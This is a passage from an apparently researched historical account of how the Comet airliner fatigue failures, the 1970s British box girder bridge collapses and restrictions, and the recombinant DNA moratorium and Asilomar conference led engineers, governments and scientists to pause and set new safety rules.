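The court's findings do not support the popular story that the Comets crashed because they had square passenger windows, and Aerossurance lists it among the common misconceptions. The Elba break began at an aerial window in the roof, and the tank aircraft's began at an escape hatch. Nobody found where the Naples break began. The passenger windows also had corners rounded to a radius of three inches, so they were not truly square.

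However, the crack that ended de Havilland's own test was at a window corner. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) describe a later tank test on another retired Comet in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*. They stripped the paint from the corners, watched the cracks grow through a periscope, and repaired most of them before they could spread rapidly. Over 11,319 pressure cycles, including those from the aircraft's earlier flights, cracks appeared at sixteen corners, the first at a passenger window above the wing.

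All the cracks started at rivet holes, not at the edges of the openings, where the general stress was highest. The rivets held a reinforcing frame around each opening, but their holes created new weak points. At the outer row of rivets, the stress had fallen to about half its value at the edge, but Atkinson and colleagues estimated that the sharp rim of a rivet hole could triple it.

Rounding the windows did not prevent fatigue cracks. University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later version with rounded windows that also cracked from its rivet holes during tests. The court blamed high stress around all the openings, which left the cabin vulnerable to any small flaw. The metallurgist A. J. Murphy advised the court that designers should lower the general stress so they could tolerate the variations that always occur in manufacture, instead of guarding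 against every tiny defect.

### From safe-life to fail-safe

De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned openings. The Air Registration Board said it would expect two complete airframes of each new type for testing, one for strength and the other for fatigue. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests, which ruled out a repeat of de Havilland's mistake.

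Designers also changed their goal. The Comet was a *safe-life* design, meaning that its makers estimated how long the structure would last without serious cracks and planned to repair or replace parts before then. This works only if the estimate is good, and when fatigue lives vary by a factor of nine, a safe limit may be too short to be economic.

In a *fail-safe* design, engineers aim for a long life but assume that something will crack, so they arrange the structure to let neighbouring parts carry the load of a broken one and to let inspectors find the damage before it becomes dangerous. For example, they fasten straps across the skin to stop a crack from spreading. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports a later analysis of the Comet's cabin, which had no such straps. According to that analysis, the cabin could have survived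 long, easily visible cracks in some positions, but not along the line of the notches in its frames.

Inspection alone could not have made the Comet safe. Observers in the later tank test knew where to look, but a crack had usually used up about 90 percent of its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long. One crack grew slowly to seven inches and then extended to about twelve feet in a single loading. In the aircraft lost off Elba, the crack was also hidden under a reinforcing plate.

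Manufacturers adopted fail-safe design in the late 1950s, and Boeing used it for the 707. But Wanhill and colleagues point out that regulators did not at first require full-scale tests of fail-safe aircraft, and later exempted some designs that resembled older ones. In 1977 a 707 lost its tailplane to fatigue, and in 1988 a Boeing 737 lost part of its cabin skin. Regulators now require full-scale tests even for designs derived from older aircraft.

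Military aviation was also slow to learn the lesson. The US Air Force had accepted its B-47 bomber based on strength tests alone, and fatigue destroyed four B-47s in March and April 1958. The Air Force kept the fleet flying under restrictions while engineers repaired more than 1,600 aircraft. Airlines would soon do much the same with the Lockheed Electra, flying it under a speed limit.

### The cost, and the lost jet market

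Fifty-six people died in the Elba and Naples crashes, 21 of them after the first stop had ended. De Havilland strengthened the original Comets, but the extra weight made them uneconomic for airlines. The Comet 2 went to the Royal Air Force instead of airlines, and the company built only one Comet 3. The redesigned Comet 4 did not enter service until 1958, four years after the government grounded the type.

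Many people believe that Britain lost the market for jet airliners because of those four years. In *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, the Science Museum notes that the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 had come to dominate the market by the time the Comet 4 appeared. De Havilland had once been years ahead. The Comet had halved the journey from London to Tokyo to a day and a half, with almost nine seats in ten filled. The Comet 4 still flew the first transatlantic jet service, on 4 October 1958, but the 707 followed on 26 October.

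The case against this view is that the 707 was a better aircraft for long routes. The original Comet carried 36 passengers and had a range of 1,750 miles, too short for a direct Atlantic crossing. The Comet 4 was larger and could cross the ocean, but the 707 was faster and carried roughly twice as many people, which made each seat cheaper to fly. Boeing must also have committed to building its prototype while the Comet was still a success, because the prototype flew in July 1954, only three months after the grounding.

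Even without the fatigue problem, airlines would probably have chosen the 707 for long routes. But de Havilland could have sold Comets for several years with little competition, and might have used the profits to develop a larger successor. The company built only 77 Comet 4s, about twice as many as all earlier versions combined.

The grounding accounts for little of those lost sales. If the government had left the certificate in force, airlines would have kept flying cabins that could burst after about a thousand flights, and more crashes would have ruined the Comet's reputation anyway. De Havilland lost its lead because it found the weakness after it had sold the aircraft. A tank test on an unused cabin before May 1952 might have delayed the Comet by months instead of years. Competitors learned the same lesson with much less loss because de Havilland published its findings and discussed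 them with manufacturers abroad.

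## Steel box girder bridges in Britain, 1970 to 1973

On 2 June 1970 part of a steel bridge under construction at Milford Haven, in Wales, buckled and fell, killing four workers. On 15 October a bridge by the same designers fell in Melbourne and killed 35. The British government appointed a committee to examine how engineers designed and built such bridges. In June 1971, on the committee's advice, the government limited traffic on 42 bridges already in use and held up work on 61 others until engineers had checked them against new rules. Both collapses had happened during construction, and the government thought the risk to finished bridges was very slight.

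### A hollow beam of thin plates

A *box girder* is a hollow beam, closed on all sides. Fairbairn's tubes at the Menai Strait were box girders with trains running inside them. In the 1960s versions, traffic ran on top and welding had replaced rivets. The closed shape resists twisting, which appealed to engineers who remembered Tacoma Narrows. Sean Brady's *West Gate Bridge collapse*, published by Engineers Ireland, traces the form's popularity to West Germany, which had many bombed bridges to replace after the war. It also repeats a rumour that aircraft engineers, forbidden to build aeroplanes, had brought the idea to bridge design.

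The Forth Road Bridge of 1964 had lattice girders and a separate roadway, whereas the Severn Bridge's welded box carried the road on its upper surface (New Steel Construction, *40 years ago progress report on the Severn Bridge*). By 1970, British engineers were planning or building dozens of box girder bridges (Firth, *Learning from history*).

Box girders used much more thin plate than earlier girders, and engineers had little experience with thin plate. For this reason, Dowling (1975) explained in *Strength of Steel Box-Girder Bridges*, many design methods for the older I-shaped girders did not apply directly to boxes. *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* reports that designers often used the old codes anyway, without revising them for structures of such different size and proportions.

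### Why thin plates buckle

If someone presses the ends of a plastic ruler together, it bows sideways long before the plastic is crushed. A steel plate in a bridge behaves similarly, except that the neighbouring plates hold its long edges in line, so it ripples between them. A perfectly flat plate starts to ripple at the *critical stress*:

σ_cr = *k* × π²*E* ÷ [12(1 − ν²)] × (*t* ÷ *b*)²

Here *t* is the plate's thickness and *b* its width between supported edges. *E* is the stiffness of the material, about 205,000 newtons per square millimetre for steel, and ν, about 0.3, describes how much steel spreads sideways when squeezed. *k* depends on how the edges are held, and is about 4 for a long plate in even compression. With these values, the formula gives roughly 741,000 × (*t* ÷ *b*)².

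Suppose a plate is 600 millimetres wide and 15 millimetres thick, and its steel yields (begins to deform permanently) at 350 newtons per square millimetre. Its critical stress is 463, so the steel yields before the plate can buckle. If the designer reduces the thickness to 10 millimetres, the critical stress drops to 206. Removing a third of the steel therefore reduces the load the plate can carry before it yields or buckles by about 60 percent.

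Designers prevent this by welding ribs, called *stiffeners*, along the plate. One rib down the middle halves *b*, which quadruples the critical stress, provided that the rib itself doesn't buckle. (A plate that has buckled may still hold, because its edges can go on carrying load after the middle has bulged.)

Real plates and ribs are never quite straight. The British rules written after the collapses included a version of an old formula for columns, which Chatterjee (1978), in *Ultimate Load Analysis and Design of Stiffened Plates in Compression*, sets out. The greatest stress in a stiffener is

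σ_max = *P* ÷ *A* + (*P*Δ ÷ *Z*) × *P*_cr ÷ (*P*_cr − *P*)

*P* is the load, *A* the area of steel carrying it, Δ the stiffener's slight initial bow and *Z* its resistance to bending. *P*_cr is the load at which a perfectly straight stiffener would buckle. The last fraction is the factor by which the load magnifies the bow. It is 2 at half the buckling load, 5 at four-fifths and 10 at nine-tenths. At four-fifths of the buckling load, a bow of 3 millimetres therefore has the same effect as an unmagnified bow of 15 millimetres.

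Welding makes the problem worse because the metal along a weld shrinks as it cools and squeezes the plate beside it, so the plate is under stress before it carries any load. In one model box that Chatterjee describes, welding alone had compressed a plate to 56 percent of its yield stress.

*Diaphragms* are plates across the inside of a box, like bulkheads in a ship. The diaphragm over a pier must carry the load from the sides of the box down to the bearings. The bearings push up on it while the sides of the box pull it down, and the simple formula for a plate in even compression does not cover this combination of forces.

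### Milford Haven, Melbourne and Koblenz

The builders at Milford Haven were extending the bridge outwards from a pier, with no support under the free end. The overhang had reached about 61 metres when the diaphragm over the pier buckled. Brady writes that designers at the time did not know how complicated the behaviour of these diaphragms was, and that the design codes did not account for it either.

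Freeman Fox and Partners had designed both the Welsh bridge and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. They called the Welsh collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event, but they rechecked their Melbourne design and recommended adding 160 tons of steel. The Melbourne bridge's owner also asked for an independent check. *Contractual lessons from construction failures* (Charrett, 2009) recounts that the consulting engineers themselves commissioned this check from an associated firm in London. An interim report in September 1970 warned of excessive stress at some of the joints, but the bridge fell before the final report arrived.

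The Melbourne contractors were building each span as two lengthwise halves, lifting them separately and joining them in the air. On the west side, one half stood about 115 millimetres higher than the other, so they loaded it with 51 tonnes of concrete blocks to bring it down, and the top plate buckled. To flatten the plate, they began removing bolts from a joint near the middle of the span. This had worked on the east side, where the buckle was smaller and there were no blocks. They had removed 37 bolts, by Brady's count, when the span collapsed.

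The Royal Commission thought that blaming the bolts alone would be entirely misleading. In a passage that Museums Victoria reproduces, it found that Freeman Fox had not given the design proper care or checked the contractor's method, and that the safety margins would have been inadequate even in the finished bridge.

A third fatal collapse came on 10 November 1971, when a bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz buckled halfway along an overhanging span. Firth gives the number of dead as 12 and Brady as 13. The buckle formed at a joint between two lengths of stiffener, which had been a weak point at West Gate too. The designers had probably kept the stiffeners there light because that spot would undergo little bending in the finished bridge, but it had to resist a good deal during construction.

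### The committee and the traffic limits

Peter Walker, the Secretary of State for the Environment, announced the British inquiry on 5 November 1970, three weeks after the Melbourne collapse and five months after the Welsh one. According to the terms of reference in Hansard, the committee was to consider whether any major box girder bridge about to be built in Britain needed rethinking because of the collapses, write interim rules for design, erection and contracts, and recommend further research. Its chairman was Alec Merrison, a physicist and the vice-chancellor of the University of Bristol. The members included consulting engineers, a professor of civil engineering and a director of a steelwork firm.

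The committee first wrote its rules for checking existing designs. The government acted on them in June 1971, before the full interim report reached Walker on 2 July. Commercial Motor's *Bridge reappraisals* told hauliers that one lane would close on each carriageway of the 42 bridges and that the checks should take "some weeks".

Walker set out the terms in a written answer in Hansard on 7 July. Bridges on trunk roads, the national routes that his department controlled, would keep their traffic limits until their designs had passed the check. Trunk road bridges under construction and 23 more at the design or tender stage had to go through the same check. Walker could only advise local authorities to do the same with their bridges. He did not know how long the checks would take, because the rules were complex and engineers needed time to master them. He would not estimate the cost of the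 traffic delays because he considered public safety more important.

The office that had designed each bridge was responsible for checking it. This was probably the quickest arrangement, because the office had the drawings and calculations, but it meant that designers were checking their own work.

Later official figures cover 51 restricted bridges in England, apparently because they include local authority bridges. Hansard listed 19 of these as free of restrictions by December 1971. On 29 March 1972, nine months after the restrictions began, a junior minister, Graham Page, reported in Hansard that engineers had checked 35 of the bridges but had not finished checking the other 16. Of the 35, 20 had passed as they stood, 6 had fully reopened after strengthening, and 9 were being strengthened or waiting for it. In December 1972 Hansard still listed 19 bridges as restricted and 56 as fully open,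 and these 75 must include bridges completed in the meantime.

Charrett reports that, in the end, 32 of the 51 bridges in service needed strengthening, as did 28 of 37 that had not yet opened. The larger and more complicated bridges were checked last, and nearly all of them must have failed, since only 15 of the first 35 had. The 32 bridges did not meet the committee's rules, but this doesn't mean they were about to fall, and in 1972 some people doubted whether the rules were right.

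### The dispute over the rules

In March 1972 The Guardian published articles questioning the Merrison rules. An MP named Duffy told the Commons that research at Imperial College, London, suggested the checks were "largely a waste of time" because its results differed from the textbooks. He asked whether this cast doubt on the planned strengthening of the Tinsley Viaduct, a large motorway bridge near Sheffield.

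Page replied that Imperial College had immediately issued a statement supporting the rules. Merrison wrote to the newspaper and, according to a written answer of 20 March in Hansard, had also advised the government that nothing in the new research made his committee doubt its rules or the strengthening already done. Page deplored the "unnecessary alarm".

These replies contained very little engineering. A review completed in 1973 by Chatterjee, a government engineer, is a better test of the rules. He reports that the committee had assumed from the start that uneven plates and welding stresses greatly weakened a box, but had found too little evidence to say by how much. It therefore had to base the rules on assumptions.

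Chatterjee compared the rules with the tests and theories he could find:

- For very flat plates with a typical amount of welding, the rules underestimated the strength found in tests by about 15 percent.
- For slightly uneven plates, they gave strengths 20 to 30 percent *higher* than one theory predicted.
- For the sides of a box, which mainly resist shear, they came out 10 to 20 percent lower than one theory where the plate's edges were firmly held.
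- For whole plates with their stiffeners, they were too cautious by up to 13 percent, because the committee counted a panel as failed once the surface of the plate began to yield.

The committee required fabricators to keep 12-millimetre plates flat to within about 1/320 of their width, and thick plates flatter still. But when Chatterjee applied the committee's own formulas to less even plates, the calculated strength of an individual plate hardly changed.

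The critics were therefore right that the science was shaky, but the checks were not the waste of time they claimed, since the known errors were mostly on the safe side and the earlier design methods had led to the collapse at Milford Haven. In 1975 Dowling, who worked at Imperial College, still considered the rules the most comprehensive available. But if the rules were too strict in places, engineers probably strengthened some bridges that did not need it.

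Another sceptic thought the committee had asked for too little. *Box Girder Bridges*, a review written after the West Gate collapse, argued that nobody could predict or control the shape of thin plates in a very large box, so calculations that assumed flat plates could not predict the box's strength. It recommended using stiffer boxes in pairs or groups, and building in concrete at many sites.

### Breaking boxes in the laboratory

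The committee commissioned tests to replace its assumptions with measurements. Researchers loaded stiffened plates, diaphragms, quarter-scale boxes and two almost full-size models until they collapsed. They did not have time to analyse all the results before the committee finished, so the government set up a working group to continue the research.

At Imperial College, Chatterjee and his colleagues measured the unevenness and welding stresses in model boxes before loading them to collapse. He then developed a theory that covered a plate's behaviour beyond first yield, where the committee had stopped. For four boxes that failed in compression, the predicted collapse loads were 95 to 100 percent of the actual ones.

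The theory did less well on some of the 36 stiffened plates that researchers in Manchester tested. Two of these carried far more than it predicted, and Chatterjee could not explain why, but on average the predictions were within 4 percent of the results. He also wrote a simpler method for designers that needed no measurements of the individual plate. Across 105 tests, its predictions averaged 92 percent of the real strength, so it usually erred on the safe side. This method became the basis for the relevant clauses of the new British Standard for steel bridges.

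By then many bridges had been free of restrictions for years. Engineers had reopened them by meeting rules the committee considered safe, while the research needed to predict their strength accurately continued.

### The final rules and the second pair of eyes

According to Hansard, a minister expected in May 1972 that rules for *new* bridges would be ready by the end of July, but the government did not announce until July 1973 that it was arranging to publish the committee's final report with interim rules for design and workmanship. The report is dated February 1973.

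Firth quotes Merrison as saying that no design code could guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", though people could do a great deal to discourage them. The committee thought the poor organisation and communication at West Gate had wider significance than the technical mistakes. It recommended that engineers with no connection to the original design check it and certify it as adequate. Independent engineers should also check the method of erection and be able to veto it. Both checks were to be complete before the relevant work began.

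At West Gate, work had continued while engineers in London were still checking the design. The contractor also never received the design calculations it needed to plan the erection, so the committee wanted contracts to state clearly who was responsible for what. It also advised clients to give contractors enough time to prepare, and to revise the timetable if work fell behind.

British bridge engineers still use independent checks. Firth (2007), in *Adding confidence and reducing risk*, describes their cost as very small compared with the benefit, especially on major projects. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but paying a few engineers to check a design certainly costs far less than a bridge collapse.

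### How far the government stopped the work

Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a government deliberately making a whole field pause to understand a problem. The Comet grounding covered one type of aircraft, and the long gap at Tacoma Narrows came mostly from war and lack of money. The British government restricted a whole class of bridges, including many with no known defect. The owner of each bridge could get the restriction lifted if the design passed the rules, after strengthening if necessary. Because every bridge had its own check, simple ones could reopen within months while engineers worked on the difficult ones.

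The government did not stop the building of box girder bridges. A list in Hansard from December 1972 shows 28 under construction, 23 for the government and 5 for local authorities. Eleven of those contracts dated from 1972, after the interim rules were issued but before the final ones. The government had decided that it could safely order new bridges if they met the interim rules. It enforced the rules on its own work and, as Hansard records, "strongly advocated" them to other authorities. It also limited traffic on bridges already open, but this did not in itself slow the building of larger ones.

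A bridge could also pass the check before engineers fully understood how it behaved. Passing meant that the bridge met the committee's best current rules, some of which were based on guesses. Waiting for Chatterjee's more accurate method would have kept lanes closed until 1978.

### What it cost

The strengthening was fairly cheap for most of the bridges with published estimates. In December 1971 the government expected to spend about £5,000 each on two road bridges and £50,000 on two motorway viaducts in the Midlands. Strengthening the Severn Bridge's boxes to meet the Merrison rules cost much more, £538,500 according to Hansard in July 1977, and work on its end supports was expected to add about £200,000. The government did not finish most of the strengthening until 1976.

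The government spent £2.28 million on bridge research over four years, according to Hansard in June 1974. This included £315,000 for work on metal fatigue, so the total overstates spending on the box girder problem.

Delay probably cost more, but nobody added it up. The Milford Haven bridge was due to be finished by March 1971, but construction stopped until October 1972, according to Structurae. Much of that delay would have followed the collapse anyway. In Bristol, an MP complained that a motorway bridge was late and that traffic was queuing for the Clifton Suspension Bridge. Page replied that the delay was "proper caution". Lane closures on dozens of busy roads for a year or more must also have wasted a great deal of drivers' time.

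Charrett reports that, in all but two exceptional bridges, strengthening added between a negligible amount and 12.5 percent more steel. Ministers expected the rules for new designs to have very little effect on weight and predicted a great future for box girders.

They were too optimistic. New Steel Construction's *History suggests bright future for steel bridges*, which summarises a lecture by the bridge designer Alan Hayward, says that box girders fell out of favour and demand for steel bridges fell. Demand recovered in the early 1980s, when automated factories made ordinary plate girders cheaper than concrete. The rules may have contributed to the decline by making box girders harder to design, but the 39 deaths in Wales and Melbourne may also have deterred clients.

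The largest bridges were an exception. New Steel Construction's *The Humber Bridge* reports that the government let work on the bridge start in 1972, with Freeman Fox as its engineers and a steel box for its deck. Its main span of 1,410 metres was the longest in the world for several years.

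## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant, or spliced, DNA. Researchers waited seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could go ahead. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued its own detailed rules. It began to relax them at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 few still mattered.

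Biologists stopped because recombinant DNA experiments might cause harm, although none had hurt anyone. Bridge engineers and aircraft makers had stopped after people died, and they had wreckage to examine. With no accident to examine, the biologists found it harder to say what they needed to find out.

### How gene splicing works

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually tells a cell how to make one protein. Bacteria keep some of their genes in small separate loops called *plasmids*, which can pass from one bacterium to another. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the basic experiment. A researcher takes plasmids out of bacteria and cuts them open with a *restriction enzyme*, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher also cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog, and mixes it with the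 plasmids. Some of the plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. When one of these plasmids is put back into a bacterium, it multiplies along with the cell, so every descendant carries the frog DNA too.

When bacteria are given DNA from another species, such as a frog, the foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of their total. But the method can supply a single gene in large quantities for study. The bacteria may also make the protein that the gene encodes, and some researchers saw early on that bacteria might one day make human insulin.

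Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) that came from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists worried that an altered K-12 might escape, survive in someone's gut and pass on a gene for resisting antibiotics, making a poison or causing tumours. They also worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an animal's DNA and inserts the pieces at random, because some pieces might contain a hidden virus.

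### Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and was already notorious for contaminating some early polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, and in June 1971 she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, was alarmed, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people.

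Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first. He consulted other scientists, found he could not rule it out, and stopped this line of work before the end of the year. Mertz had already decided to give up the experiment, partly because she was uneasy about where genetic engineering might lead.

In 1972 Mertz discovered that a restriction enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it join readily, which made splicing far easier. She used it to join SV40 to a plasmid, then destroyed the product with heat instead of putting it into bacteria, giving up a good chance of being the first to clone a gene. *A Controversy On Tape* (2025), another of the anniversary histories, states that Berg's team put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. Yi, in a more detailed account, says that nobody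 in the laboratory tried.

In January 1973 Berg helped organise a meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. The roughly 100 scientists who attended found no proof that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Afterwards Berg had his staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to it. None had fallen ill, but the result suggested that a spliced organism could easily pass from a test tube to a scientist.

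The biologist Norton Zinder, quoted in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), gave one reason for such lapses. Most people entering the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves. Many still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

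### The Berg letter

By the spring of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, where it functioned. Boyer described this in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting in New Hampshire. Two younger scientists asked the organisers for time to discuss the dangers. Those still present on the last morning voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and to publish the letter.

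The academy turned to Berg, who called a small meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then Cohen, Boyer and Berg's student John Morrow had copied frog genes in bacteria. People were also writing to ask for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg was shocked, as his private decision had evidently not restrained others.

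Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** covered new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
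- **Type 2** covered joining all or part of the DNA of a cancer-causing virus, or any other animal virus, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

Scientists could still put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but the letter asked them to weigh such plans carefully. It asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to oversee experiments measuring the hazards, find ways to limit the spread of the new molecules and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

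The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition could be met without the first, because a biologist who can keep a microbe inside the laboratory does not need to know what it would do outside. At Asilomar the scientists relied mainly on containment, and most measurements of the hazards came later.

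### Who complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) both say that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of known breaches. It is plausible because the field was small, its leading figures had signed the letter, and the moratorium was to last only until a conference the following winter.

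Some scientists stopped work they had already begun. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, halted his Type 1 experiments and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing that some limits should be tighter. Others complied with less enthusiasm. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Cohen had threatened to write a rival letter because he feared that the committee, which had no plasmid specialists, would single out his field. Berg then invited him to sign, and he did. In London, the bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained in *Nature* that the Americans could have been less pompous.

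Funding bodies soon put more pressure on scientists to follow the request. The French government's research agency applied a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how British scientists should respond.

An earlier attempt to rely on promises had gone less well. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had bred hybrids of SV40 and a virus that infects human airways, and he would share them only with scientists who signed a promise to handle them safely. Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it.

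### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms presented proposals. Specialists in each area suspected that strangers were about to restrict their research.

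Anderson asked the members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic, and they admitted they had very little such experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter, but he now wanted to end the moratorium without the restrictions in the plasmid group's report. Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Two years earlier, Watson had objected when a speaker at the tumour-virus meeting suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer.

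Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to get the discussion moving. He asked whether anyone believed the work was completely free of hazard. Then he led a session on making bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which gave the participants a way to restart research without first settling how dangerous it was. That night a group of scientists worked on designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

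Lawyers spoke on the third evening. One explained what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill and sued, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and shortly before lunch on the last day Berg asked for a show of hands. Almost everyone voted for the statement. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against, and two other scientists later said they had too. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

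Critics have objected to the guest list ever since. Berg chose the participants, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Philippe Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, thought the conference lacked ecologists with a global point of view. Anderson thought there were too few experts on infectious disease, and called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss it. The organisers considered inviting the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, but decided not to.

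The conference also excluded the genetic engineering of people and the use of gene splicing in weapons, which David Baltimore, another of the organisers, ruled out in his opening remarks. The 150 scientists probably could not have settled those subjects as well in three and a half days, but the press had been discussing them for years. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) finds that talk of "human genetic engineering" was so common by 1973 that one medical magazine promised "No Brave New World". According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), Berg himself had argued over the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering with about eighty colleagues until midnight in Sicily in the summer of 1971. The narrow agenda at Asilomar was therefore a choice, and it made agreement easier.

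Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg knew about the application before the conference, but most participants did not. Yi reports that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

The conference's report, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so protection should start high and change as people learned more. The statement described four levels:

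| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into the safest bacteria available | No sucking liquids up by mouth, restricted entry, enclosed cabinets for work that makes a spray |
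| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into weakened bacteria | Gloves, and air pressure kept low so that air leaks inwards |
| High | Giving a dangerous human pathogen resistance to further drugs | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

Mammals ranked above frogs because of a reasonable guess that their DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, but nobody had measured the difference.

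Berg and colleagues advised against doing three kinds of experiment at all: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. The moratorium had therefore ended for most of the experiments it covered, but the conference had added some new restrictions.

The NIH's advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976, after a public hearing. They set four levels of *physical containment*, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of *biological containment*, meaning the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

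Ordinary K-12 provided the lowest level of biological containment, EK1. For EK2, scientists altered the strain so that, for example, it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. On average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so at that limit about ten would survive a one-millilitre spill. EK3 had the same survival limit but required scientists to confirm it by feeding the bacteria to animals.

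For each kind of experiment, the guidelines specified the levels of physical and biological containment required. Researchers who used a safer organism could work in a less secure laboratory, which gave them a reason to develop safer organisms.

### Why funders could enforce the rules

The NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States, and scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH's penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, made it harder for him to get new ones.

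Private companies had no such grants to lose. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, many of them meant to close this gap, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many companies submitted their plans to the NIH anyway, and in January 1980 the agency added a formal procedure for these submissions.

Some towns and states made the NIH rules compulsory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked for a six-month halt to all work at levels P3 and P4. It appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

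### Measuring a risk that the rules restricted

The people at Asilomar recognised that they were restricting experiments because nobody knew whether the work was dangerous, and that doing those experiments was the most direct way to find out. Kourilsky later wrote that the analysis of benefits and hazards was "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". Even Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in July 1975 and was responsible for its guidelines, wrote in his memoir of the controversy that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the real risks.

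There were ways around the problem, however. For an altered bacterium to harm the public, several things had to happen in turn:

chance of harm = chance of escape × chance of survival × chance that the gene spreads or acts × chance that it then causes disease

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If any one factor is tiny, the product is tiny too. Scientists could study some of the factors without splicing any genes. Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, had tested how long ordinary K-12 survives in the human gut after being swallowed, and how readily it passes plasmids to other bacteria there. They told the Asilomar conference that the risk of transfer was low. Their evidence attracted little attention because the debate was moving too fast for people to absorb it.

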